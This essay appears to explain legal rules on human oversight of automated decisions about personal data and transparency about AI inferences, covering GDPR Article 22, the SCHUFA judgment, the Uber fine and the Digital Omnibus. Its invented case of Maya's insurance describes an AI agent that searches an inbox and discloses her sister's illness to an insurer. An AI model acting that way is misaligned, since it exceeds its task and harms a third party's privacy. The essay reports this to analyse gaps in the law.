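# Human oversight of AI decisions about personal data, and transparency about what AI infers

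## The two proposed rules and the terms they use

Legislators, regulators and researchers have proposed two rules for artificial intelligence (AI) that handles personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. The first, human oversight, is that AI should not make important decisions with or about people's data without a human overseeing those decisions. The second, transparency, is that people should learn when AI processes their data and what it infers about them. French legislators wrote a version of each rule into a statute in the 1970s, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 contains later versions of both.

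The oversight rule is meant to keep a machine's mistake or bias from determining the outcome of someone's loan, job or benefit case before a person has looked at it. Privacy regulators from around the world warn in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) that AI decisions can seriously harm people's rights, particularly where nobody competent oversees the system or where the person concerned cannot effectively challenge the outcome. Human oversight, in the broad sense, is any arrangement that lets a person understand, check, change or stop what an AI system does. It includes watching a system while it runs and reviewing a decision after someone complains.

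The transparency rule addresses secrecy, since people cannot correct a conclusion they have never heard of. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns that individuals may not know that a machine is making decisions about them. In the US, the Executive Office of the President's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) states the rule plainly: "You should know that an automated system is being used", and you should understand how and why it contributes to outcomes that affect you. The rule therefore requires both notice and explanation. A notice is a general statement, usually given beforehand, that AI is in use and for what purpose. An explanation describes how a particular inference or decision about one person was reached.

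An organisation could follow either rule and ignore the other. A bank might have an officer check every refusal but tell applicants nothing, or it might publish a full description of its scoring model but use it to refuse applicants without human review. However, oversight on request depends on transparency, as the Global Privacy Assembly recognised, because people won't know to ask for a review if they don't know a machine made the decision.

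### Terms

A data decision is either a choice about personal data (to collect, read, combine, share or delete it) or a choice about a person based on such data. Forwarding a medical letter is a data decision, and so is refusing someone insurance because of what the letter says. The law on automated decisions developed around refusals like this. AI agents also make many small decisions to read or forward data, and it is much less clear which of these are "important" enough for the first rule to apply.

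An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, browsers and payment accounts. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), lists the usual traits, including working without constant human intervention, acting on outside services, and keeping a memory. The trait that matters most for the two rules is that the agent chooses which data to use. Berrick (2025) explains in *Minding Mindful Machines*, written for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, that the user supplies the task but neither the user nor the designer specifies how to carry it out. An agent asked to project a product's sales may decide that it needs two years of figures, fetch them, and turn to other documents if the figures contain errors.

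This is fairly harmless with sales figures, but Berrick adds that agents may be most valuable where the data is most sensitive: a person's email, calendar, investments or medical care. Hahn and Alva (2026), in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work*, describe the result as close to "delegated action". They worry that the system may take more data than the task requires, move it from one setting to another, and act before the user fully understands what happened.

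An inference is a conclusion about a person that the person did not supply and that somebody, or some system, derived from other data. A pharmacy's software might conclude from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant. The conclusion may be wrong, and it may also be right and something she had told no one. (Whether data protection law treats such conclusions as her personal data is a question of its own.)

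Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, splits it into generating a profile, by looking for patterns in data, and applying the profile, by treating someone based on it. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) quotes guidelines from European regulators, who say that a business is not profiling if it groups its customers by age or gender merely to get a statistical overview, because it draws no conclusion about any individual.

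In data protection law, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data and that answers for the processing. An organisation that deploys an agent and sets its purposes keeps this responsibility when it hands the work to the agent, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. When an employer's agent books a business trip, the AEPD suggests picturing an office assistant or a travel agency doing the same work with the same diary, and starting the legal analysis from there.

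The user is the person who gives an AI system its task. The affected person is the person whose data the system uses or whom a decision is about. They are often the same person, which is probably why people discussing "the human" in human oversight so easily conflate them.

### Maya's insurance

An invented case shows why they need to be kept separate. Maya tells her AI agent to find cheaper health insurance. The agent reads through her inbox, finds a letter from a clinic, and enters her diagnosis in an insurer's online form. It also mentions her sister's illness, which the sister had described in an email, in the box for family history. The insurer's model infers from this that Maya has a further risk, and it raises the price. The case involves at least five data decisions.

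| Data decision | Who could have overseen it | Who would need to know, and what |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the inbox | Maya, by limiting the search beforehand; the agent's supplier, through its default settings | Maya: which messages the agent opened. Her correspondents: that an AI system read what they wrote |
| The agent enters Maya's diagnosis | Maya, before the form goes off | Maya: which insurer receives the diagnosis |
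| The agent mentions the sister's illness | Maya, by deleting the line; the sister, had anyone asked her | The sister: that an insurer now holds a fact about her health, and how it got there |
| The insurer's model infers a further risk | An employee of the insurer who can examine the inference | Maya: what the model inferred and from which data. The sister: that her illness played a part |
| The insurer's model raises the price | An underwriter with the power to change it | Maya: that a model set the price, and why |

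While the agent is working, Maya is the user. Once the insurer receives the form, it is the user of a different system, and Maya is an affected person with no more control over the pricing model than any other applicant. Her sister is never a user, but she becomes an affected person when the agent opens her email.

Suppose the agent had stopped to show Maya the finished form, and she had approved it. A human would have overseen the disclosure, but Maya's sister would still have her illness in an insurer's records without knowing it. A complete log of the agent's actions in Maya's app would not help her sister either. So a rule that only requires "a human" to approve, or "people" to be told, can work for the user without protecting the person whose secret it was.

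The AEPD guidance identifies both parts of this problem in organisations. Email accounts that an agent can search hold data about many people besides the user, and each call the agent makes to an outside service is in effect a disclosure, which the user may never see because it is not the end result of the task. The guidance does not cover agents in domestic use, though it notes that legal duties may arise there too. The insurer is plainly the controller for the inference and the price, but it is harder to say who, if anyone, is the controller for what Maya's own agent did with her sister's email.

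People also do this to each other without AI. *Privacy Commissioner's Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases Involving Misuse of Employers' Personal Data* (2026), from Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, describes domestic workers who gave lenders their employers' names, addresses and telephone numbers when applying for loans. The employers were in the same position as Maya's sister, except that they found out when the workers defaulted and the lenders' calls, messages and overdue notices began to arrive. The commissioner found that the workers had broken the rule against using someone's data for a new purpose without consent.

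### From the French law of 1978 to AI agents

The French data protection law of 1978 contained both rules, in consecutive articles. Its final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), dates from December 1977. Article 2 covered decisions that involve judging human behaviour. Courts could not base such decisions on an automated profile of the person at all, while public authorities and private bodies could use a profile if it was not the sole basis. Article 3 gave every person the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when its results were invoked against them. The inclusion of reasoning is striking for its date because it goes well beyond notice that a computer is in use.

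Bygrave counts less than a handful of countries with provisions of this kind before the EU acted. The European Commission took up the idea in 1990, arguing that people lose their influence over powerful institutions when those institutions make decisions based solely on a person's "data shadow", the image of the person that the records make up. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive then required member states to grant people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or other significant effects if it rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, for instance their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. Article 12(a) added a right to know the logic involved.

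As Bygrave reads it, a member state could comply with Article 15 just by letting people object to automated decisions, which could go ahead if no one objected. Lazcoz and de Hert describe the article as rarely enforced, poorly understood and easily circumvented. The GDPR replaced the directive and kept a reworked version of the right as its Article 22.

Throughout this period, concern typically centred on scoring systems, which organisations ran to help set a person's credit rating, insurance premium or welfare entitlement. In 2025 and 2026 the concern spread to agents, software that individuals run on their own accounts or that employers run across a whole office. *Global Privacy Assembly discusses privacy norms for AI era* (ZUM News, 2025) reports that Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the Signal messaging app, warned privacy regulators meeting in Seoul in September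 2025 that agents "are designed to operate without explicit authorization", even when they reach sensitive information. The oversight resolution from the same assembly still deals with organisations that make decisions about people, and has no passage on personal agents.

Regulators soon afterwards addressed agents directly. The AEPD issued 71 pages of guidance in February 2026, following a shorter analysis by the UK regulator (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Spain Issues Comprehensive Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*). The Hong Kong regulator issued guidance on agents in August, on the same day as its findings about the loan applications. On 4 December, the Irish regulator, which leads EU supervision of a number of global technology companies, said it had been in contact in recent weeks with several of them about AI agents and the training of related models (Data Protection Commission,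 2026, *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*).

Lawyers disagree about how well the older rules fit. Hahn and Alva see no reason to exempt AI from ordinary privacy principles. Min, in *The ADM moment*, expects privacy law to govern agents more than AI statutes do, and points to new rules on automated decisions due to take effect in Australia on 10 December 2026 and in California on 1 January 2027. Minssen, in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, argues that agents with open-ended goals upset assumptions behind data protection law, including consent and the principle that data should serve a stated purpose. Maya's case gives some support to each view. The insurer's duties are familiar, but her instruction to the agent is harder to fit to the older rules, because "find cheaper insurance" states a goal without limiting how data may be used to reach it.

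### Reasons given for the rules

Dignity is one of the four main reasons supporters give for the rules. Bygrave suggests that being judged by a machine can itself insult a person, at least when they had no reason to expect it. In a later chapter, *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, he also bases the demand for explanations on dignity, through what he calls "cognitive sovereignty", a person's ability and entitlement to understand their surroundings and their place in them with reasonable accuracy.

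Another reason is to correct errors. The affected person often knows facts about the case that are missing from the data, but she can use them to correct an error only if she learns of the decision and can tell someone who has the power to change it.

Lazcoz and de Hert rate accountability as the most important reason for human intervention. In the 1990s, the Commission feared that officials would give too much weight to a computer's seemingly objective result and so abdicate their responsibilities. Requiring a human to intervene keeps the controller answerable for what its systems do.

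The last is control over one's own data, which the *Blueprint* from the Executive Office of the President calls "agency over how data about you is used".

These reasons do not all support the same arrangements. Dignity remains a reason even if the machine is always right, but error correction becomes a weaker one if human reviewers turn out to miss the errors. A controller might satisfy accountability by making a named manager answer for a system, without having anyone look at each case. Control over data belongs to the person the data is about, who may not be the person using the AI. That reason counts most for Maya's sister, whom no insurer has judged or charged.

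## When a decision counts as made by a machine alone

Whether the law requires a human to be involved in pricing Maya's insurance depends on how it classifies the insurer's decision. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ...", if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly" affects them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) breaks this into three conditions: there must be a decision, automated processing must be its only basis, and its effects must be serious enough. If any condition fails, Article 22 and its safeguards don't apply, although the rest of the GDPR still does. An insurer that can describe its pricing as human work therefore avoids Article 22, which gives it a reason to do so even when the human does very little.

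### The parts of Article 22

Guidelines issued in 2017 by the Article 29 Working Party, the group of EU regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), say that a decision is based "solely" on automated processing unless human involvement is meaningful rather than token. A decision therefore still falls under Article 22 if the reviewer approves every score. Otherwise, a bank could avoid the article by paying someone to click "confirm" on every refusal. The EDPB endorsed the guidelines in 2018. They do not bind courts, but EU regulators work from them.

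The threshold for effects is vaguer. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or contractual status, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives two examples of "similarly significant" effects, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. (A recital is a paragraph in the preamble of an EU law that guides interpretation but creates no duties.) The Working Party added factors including how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes someone. By these standards, most targeted advertising falls outside the article, and an insurer's refusal to cover Maya would surely fall inside it. A price rise is harder to classify. An increase of a few euros a month probably would not count, and a doubling that makes cover unaffordable for her probably would, but the regulation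 doesn't set a cutoff between them.

A recent case clearly met all three conditions. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 and the separate duty to inform people, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's systems could automatically suspend drivers whom they flagged for fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and that persistently low ratings could end in permanent deactivation. It also reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022.

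Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that no human reviewed the deactivations. The regulator therefore did not have to decide how much review would have been enough. Regulators rarely enforced the rule in its 1995 form, but Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, calls this fine the second-largest ever under European privacy law. Uber has appealed.

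Article 22 has three exceptions. A controller may leave a decision entirely to software if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person gives explicit consent. Where the controller relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Health data, ethnicity and other "special categories" of data can be used in an automated decision only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. Maya's insurer is using a diagnosis, so the need to price her contract would not be enough by itself.

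Article 22 therefore provides for human involvement at two points. If a human has a real part in making the decision, the article does not apply. If the controller relies on the contract or consent exception instead, a human gets involved only after the decision, and only if the affected person asks. This second protection is much weaker for someone who does not know that a machine refused her, because she is unlikely to ask.

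Most of the argument about the exceptions concerns the word "necessary". A human could make almost any decision that software makes, only more slowly and at greater expense, so it is not obvious that automation is ever strictly necessary for a contract. The Working Party read the word less strictly than that, though still narrowly. It accepted in its guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to draw up the shortlist, but it did not specify a minimum number of applications.

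### The SCHUFA judgment

Often one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sells lenders an estimate of how likely a person is to repay. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score and erase allegedly incorrect data. SCHUFA supplied the score and an outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, since the lender had refused the loan.

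In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA in case C-634/21, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, mainly to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could ask the lender how the score came about, but the lender would not know. The bureau would know, but the rules on automated decisions would not require it to explain the score to her. If the lender also had an employee sign the refusal, Article 22 might not apply to anyone.

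The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. The Working Party had taken the same view. The ruling settles this question for the GDPR. Bygrave had found it open in the 1995 directive.

Under the judgment, the status of SCHUFA's work depends, awkwardly, on what its customers do. A score could be an automated decision when a bank follows it almost every time, but only information when another lender reads it alongside payslips and an interview. The bureau may not know how each lender uses its scores. It can ask them, write conditions into its contracts, or treat every score as a decision, which is probably the safest option. The Court also did not say how strong "strongly" has to be, so it is hard to classify a lender that departs from the score in a fifth of cases.

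The reasoning does not seem limited to credit. Rijo applies it to landlords who use a score to choose tenants, and it would apply equally well to a firm that sells employers ratings of job applicants or sells Maya's insurer a health risk score. In each case, the supplier could count in law as the one making the decision, even though a customer's employee enters the result.

### The British and American designs

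The UK kept most of the EU definition but now generally allows companies to make solely automated decisions, even significant ones. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. The company must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The old restrictive approach still applies to decisions that use special category data. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so a future government could widen or narrow the regime without a new act.

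In lending, the practical difference between the UK and the EU may be small. A French lender that can rely on the contract exception and a British lender that needs no exception both have to offer human review afterwards. The difference is bigger for a company that has no exception. In the EU, Uber would have to show that suspending a driver by software was necessary for the contract, or else involve a person before the suspension. In the UK, the suspension would be allowed by default, and the dispute would be over whether Uber's safeguards were good enough.

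California's regulator finalised its rules in July 2025, but businesses do not have to comply until 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking in a "significant decision". They do not apply to a business whose staff meet three conditions for human involvement. A decision counts as significant if it concerns financial and lending services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. Businesses therefore don't have to guess what counts, as they would with an open phrase like "similarly significant", but the rules do not cover anything missing from the list. Insurance is not on it, so the price of Maya's policy would not trigger the rules however large the increase.

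For decisions on the list, people have a right to opt out, which means they can tell a business not to use the technology on them. A business can refuse if it offers an appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. Employers can also refuse when they use a tool for hiring or allocating work, if the tool does what they use it for and does not unlawfully discriminate. A job applicant may therefore be unable to avoid the software or appeal to a human under these rules.

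An opt-out also requires the affected person to notice the offer, understand it and use it before the decision, when she mainly wants the loan or the job and may suspect that objecting will count against her. A prohibition protects people who do none of this, but it also stops people from getting a fast automated answer they might have preferred, unless the company can fit the decision into an exception.

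Colorado's legislature chose a broader definition than any of these in its AI Act of 2024. The act covered systems that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in making one, so it could cover a system that only makes recommendations, even if a human seriously considers them before deciding. Decisions about insurance counted as consequential. Under pressure to rewrite the act, the legislature later postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026. The 2024 text is better treated as an example of a broad definition than as a guide to what companies now have to do in Colorado.

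### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU data law. The proposed wording, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would have removed the phrase about a right not to be subject to automated decisions. Under the new wording, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three exceptions applies. The contract exception would have applied "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise".

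Removing the word "right" may have a limited effect, since both versions allow a solely automated decision when an exception applies and forbid it when none does. The change would matter in doubtful cases, because courts usually read exceptions to a right narrowly and have less reason to be strict with a list of conditions for something the law permits.

The change to the contract exception matters more. As the article stands, a lender has to argue that automation is necessary. Under the Commission's wording, it could argue instead that the *decision* is necessary, whether a person or a machine makes it. Because every lender has to decide whether to lend and every insurer has to set a price, the exception would then cover a large share of the commercial decisions that Article 22 is meant to restrict. The remaining protections would be the stricter rule on special categories of data and the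 right to human intervention afterwards, which the Commission did not propose to remove.

The Commission gave legal certainty as its reason, and the argument has some merit. If the contract exception fails whenever a human could have made the decision, it will almost never apply, and lenders will turn to explicit consent instead. People who urgently need a loan will consent to almost anything, so a strict reading probably gains them little. The Commission also maintained that the Omnibus as a whole would not lower the protection of fundamental rights, and it wanted controllers to choose the less intrusive option where several automated methods work equally well.

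However, the current reading requires a company to give some reason why a person cannot review the case first. Under the Commission's version, saving money would be reason enough. The reform would also have come only two years after the Court of Justice confirmed in SCHUFA that Article 22 is a prohibition. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, counted the structure of Article 22 among the "core structural elements" of the GDPR in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), and it welcomed the news that member states had removed the change.

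They had deleted the amendment in February 2026, in the first compromise text from the Council, the institution in which national governments negotiate EU laws. It returned about two months later. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a new version that keeps the right, the prohibition and the three exceptions as they are in the GDPR. The new version moves the Commission's point about contracts from the article into recital 38, which would state that there is no requirement "that the decision could be taken only by solely automated processing".

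This preserved Article 22's structure for its defenders and gave the Commission much of what it wanted on contracts. A recital cannot override the article it accompanies, so a court could still insist on a strict test of necessity, but it would need a reason to depart from the legislature's own explanation. The point remained in recital 38 in both the May compromise (Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus*, 2026) and the draft negotiating mandate of 22 June (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). Under the June draft, the fact that a human could take the decision "does not prevent the controller" from leaving it to software.

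National governments did not agree on the package until 21 October, when their ambassadors approved the mandate. Germany and seven other states had asked for more time in June, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an account by the industry association AAVIT, and an attempt to agree on 7 October also failed. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes the last changes as stronger protection for trade secrets and a report on whether the obligations are proportionate for small companies. Neither concerns Article 22, which suggests that the June solution survived, although the wording in the mandate could differ. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports German complaints about the lack of an impact assessment and about the rules on cookies, so the vote is probably weak evidence of views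 on automated decisions.

The European Parliament has no position yet, and negotiations cannot begin until it does. In June, a joint draft report from its civil liberties and industry committees largely preserved safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the camps still far apart in October. Rudl expects a position in February 2027. In March 2026 the EU's heads of government called for agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of the year, a deadline the Digital Omnibus will miss. Until the institutions agree on a change, Article 22 as adopted in 2016 remains the law.

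### A filter that hides applicants

Suppose 400 people apply for a job and software ranks them. The recruiter sees only the top 20, reads those applications carefully, interviews five people and hires one. She makes the decisions about those 20, but the software's ranking eliminates the other 380 without anyone reading their applications.

The other 380 people lost their chance of the job when the software ranked them, and no human looked at their applications. It makes sense to apply the definition to each person separately. Automated processing was the only basis for rejecting anyone the recruiter never saw, however carefully the recruiter reviewed the shortlist, and recital 71 lists recruiting without human intervention as a significant effect.

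An employer's objection that its software only ranked applicants and rejected nobody looks weak after SCHUFA, since a score is no more a rejection than a ranking is. The objection is stronger if the recruiter regularly scrolls down the list. If she could scroll down but never does, the ranking has decided the outcome for everyone she doesn't see, and an option she never uses should not change whether the decision counts as made by a machine alone.

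The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers and reported in 2026 that many of them probably make solely automated hiring decisions without recognising it. Thirty employers are too few to estimate how common this is in the UK, and "probably" is the regulator's judgement about the processes it discussed with them. Still, the mistake is to be expected if employers think about their recruiters and forget the applicants those recruiters never meet. Even the UK's permissive rules allow solely automated decisions only if the employer tells applicants about them and offers a human review, and an employer that believes a human decides has no reason to do either.

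The EU exception for contracts might cover the filter if there are enough applications. Reading 400 applications at three minutes each takes 20 hours. That is tedious and costs money, but it is feasible, so the employer would have trouble showing that automation is necessary as the exception is currently interpreted. The Council's draft of Recital 38 would make the employer's argument much easier.

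### A human who signs off a score

Suppose a loan officer receives 200 applications a day, each with a score and a recommendation, and has to approve or refuse every one. Although she sees each case, the decision is still solely automated if she has no real influence on the result. An outsider will find it difficult to establish whether she does.

How often she disagrees with the model is ambiguous evidence. If she follows its recommendation in 199 cases out of 200, she may be accepting its recommendations without considering them, or the model may be good and she may have caught the one case that mattered. The time she has is better evidence. In an eight-hour day, she can spend less than two and a half minutes on each application, including those that ought to take an hour. It would also help to know whether she can see anything besides the score, and what her manager says when she overrules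 it.

Under SCHUFA, a credit bureau makes an automated decision if the lender's officer draws strongly on its score, even if she does just enough for the lender to call the refusal a human decision. The applicant can then invoke Article 22 against the bureau. This helps protect applicants from token human review, but only when the score comes from outside the lender. If a bank calculates its own score, the applicant has no separate company to turn to, and whether Article 22 applies depends again on how much the officer really does.

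Uber could have put an employee in the same position, with a list of flagged drivers and a button to suspend them. On the Working Party's reading, Article 22 would still have covered the suspensions, but the Dutch regulator would have had a much harder case to prove because it would have needed evidence of what the employee did in practice.

### An agent's chain of small choices

Article 22 assumes that someone can identify the decision, which can be difficult with an AI agent. Suppose a manager asks an agent to put together a project team from a staff of 60. The agent checks calendars, skips people with incomplete profiles, summarises old performance reviews, drops people whose summaries do not mention the right software, and gives the manager six names. She approves them. One employee, who never completed his profile, misses this project and the next four. A year later he has less experience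 than his colleagues and does not get a promotion.

None of the agent's steps had a legal effect on him, and skipping an incomplete profile was a very minor choice. The refused promotion was significant, but a human made that decision in good faith, using a record that the agent helped to create. If a court examines each step separately, it will find no automated decision.

The law can be read in ways that avoid this. In SCHUFA the Court of Justice said that a "decision" can include a number of acts that affect a person in different ways, so a court could treat the whole selection as one decision and ask what determined its result. The manager's approval would not help much, because it covered six names and the employee's was not among them, which puts him in the same position as the applicant below the fold. But SCHUFA was about a single score and the Uber case was about the suspension of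 an account, and adding up five team selections over a year would be a considerable step. California's rules may be easier to apply here, since they count allocating work as an employment decision and nobody has to prove that missing one project was significant.

Article 22 fits Maya's own agent even less well. The agent chose which insurers to ask, and this may have affected what she pays as much as anything the insurer's model did. But she gave it the task, she can refuse the policy it finds, and the GDPR does not apply to individuals who process data for purely personal or household purposes. Her sister is in a worse position. When the agent typed the sister's illness into the form, it decided nothing about the sister's rights, money or job. Article 22 therefore does not treat this as a decision about her, and does not require human involvement in the choice she would most have wanted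 a person to think about.

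## What human oversight has to consist of

Article 22 stops applying once a human has a real part in a decision, so whether it applies depends on what counts as a real part. A person can approve each decision before it takes effect, supervise the system as it runs, with the power to stop it, or review a decision after someone complains. The Global Privacy Assembly uses "human oversight" for the whole process and "human review" for the stage after a decision, when the affected person can give their side.

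### Approval, supervision and review

Approval before each decision works best against mistakes that show up in a single file. An underwriter who reads Maya's clinic letter before the insurer quotes a price may notice that the model treated a suspected illness as confirmed, and can correct this before Maya pays anything. The EDPS considers oversight most consequential at this stage, before the output has any effect. But the underwriter will find it hard to notice if the model sets higher prices for people from one district than for their neighbours, because she reads one file at a time and each price may look reasonable by itself.

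A supervisor monitors many decisions at once, usually by checking samples and error rates, and can pause the system. She may spot a difference between districts, or a jump in refusals after a software update. This may be the only practical form of oversight for a system that decides faster than anyone can read, and the Global Privacy Assembly accepts sampling for such systems. But the people whose cases alert her have already received a wrong decision, and no one checks the decisions outside the sample.

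Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets five of them wrong in the same way. The supervisor reads a random tenth, the example rate in the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* of May 2026. On about 59% of days she will see none of the five errors. Over five days she has a 93% chance of seeing at least one, so she will probably detect a persistent fault within a week, provided she recognises the error when she reads it. By then 25 people will have had a wrong decision, and she will have read, on average, two or three of their files.

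The EDPS report of 2025 quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She concluded that the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Review after a complaint brings in facts that only the complainant has. Maya might tell the insurer that her sister is adopted, in which case the sister's illness is not evidence of Maya's inherited risk. No underwriter or supervisor could have found that in the data. But the review comes late, and a corrected decision is of little use to someone who has already missed a flight or lost a flat. It also depends on people complaining, which they rarely do about mistakes in their favour. If a lender's model approves loans that borrowers can't repay, complaints are unlikely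 to reveal the mistake until the borrowers are in trouble.

### What makes involvement meaningful

A company can do any of these in form only. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) rule out a "token gesture" and require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, who should consider all the relevant data.

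California's regulator arrived at nearly the same test. According to a summary of the rules by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

The Global Privacy Assembly and the EDPS go into more detail, but their documents have less legal force. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025), the Assembly includes over 140 authorities from more than 90 countries, and only the US Federal Trade Commission abstained on the resolution. The resolution shows wide agreement among regulators but creates no duties for companies. The EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, wrote its checklist for them to assess themselves and says it is not a formal test of compliance.

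| Condition | European guidelines, 2017 | California's rules | Global Privacy Assembly resolution, 2025 | EDPS checklist, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Competence to change the decision | Ability to interpret and use the output | Expertise in the subject and training in the system's limits | Training that includes known failures |
| Information | All relevant data | The output and other relevant information | The system's logic, its training data and the context of the case | Confidence scores and reasons in plain language |
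| Time | No separate condition | No separate condition | Enough time and a reasonable workload | A maximum workload per shift, with no other tasks alongside |
| Authority | Power to change the decision | Power to make or change the decision | The same, without fear of repercussions | The same, plus power to halt the whole system |
| Checks on the reviewer | A record of the human's role in the impact assessment | No separate condition | Planted errors and a record of the reviewer's decisions | Planted errors, override logs and a second reviewer |

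**Knowledge.** The reviewer has to understand both the subject and the system. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator AEPD, gives the example of an automated diagnosis, which a health professional from the right specialty would have to assess. Even a good cardiologist may not know that a program reads scans from older machines badly. The EDPS therefore recommends training reviewers on cases the system got wrong, and reassessing the oversight arrangement when the software changes, because an update can make earlier training obsolete.

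The Global Privacy Assembly adds that the reviewer needs to know what her job is. She might be checking a finished decision, accepting or rejecting a recommendation, or treating the AI's output as one factor among many. A manager who leaves this vague can later describe the reviewer's role in whichever way suits the company.

**Information.** A reviewer who sees only a score has nothing to check it against. The AEPD says the reviewer must also be able to consider facts that the system left out, and the Global Privacy Assembly suggests letting the reviewer question the affected person where appropriate. But giving reviewers more information can reduce privacy. To find out whether the model misread Maya's clinic letter, the underwriter has to read it, so one more person learns her diagnosis. The Assembly and the EDPS would both limit what reviewers see to what the decision requires. That keeps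 irrelevant files private, but it doesn't help Maya, because the underwriter has to check her diagnosis.

**Time.** The AEPD gives the example of a reviewer who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day, and would have to read 21 pages a minute. California's conditions don't explicitly require that reviewers have enough time, but a court could probably read that requirement into them, because analysing an output takes time. The EDPS suggests quotas, and "cool-down" periods for reviewers who handle high-stakes or distressing cases.

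None of these authorities sets a minimum time for human review. That leaves no clear rule to follow, but it is sensible because the time needed depends on the task. The EDPS report notes that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether the driver is committing an offence.

**Authority.** A manager can take away the power that a reviewer's job description gives her. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, so on paper they would have met California's condition. But the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or even forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

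Incentives can prevent proper review just as a ban can. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. To address this, the Global Privacy Assembly proposes evaluating reviewers on how diligently they work, regardless of what they decide.

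The EDPS report takes one further condition from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues, that the reviewer must have "fitting intentions", meaning that she actually tries to reduce the risk to the people affected. This covers a gap in the other conditions. An underwriter with ample time, full information and complete authority could examine every price carefully and change only those that are too low. Her review would meet California's conditions for human involvement, but it might leave customers like Maya worse off than the model alone would have.

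**Checks on the reviewer.** An organisation can have all of this in place and still not know whether it works. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. As with the loan officer who rarely overrules her model, that figure alone doesn't show whether the officers were checking the recommendations.

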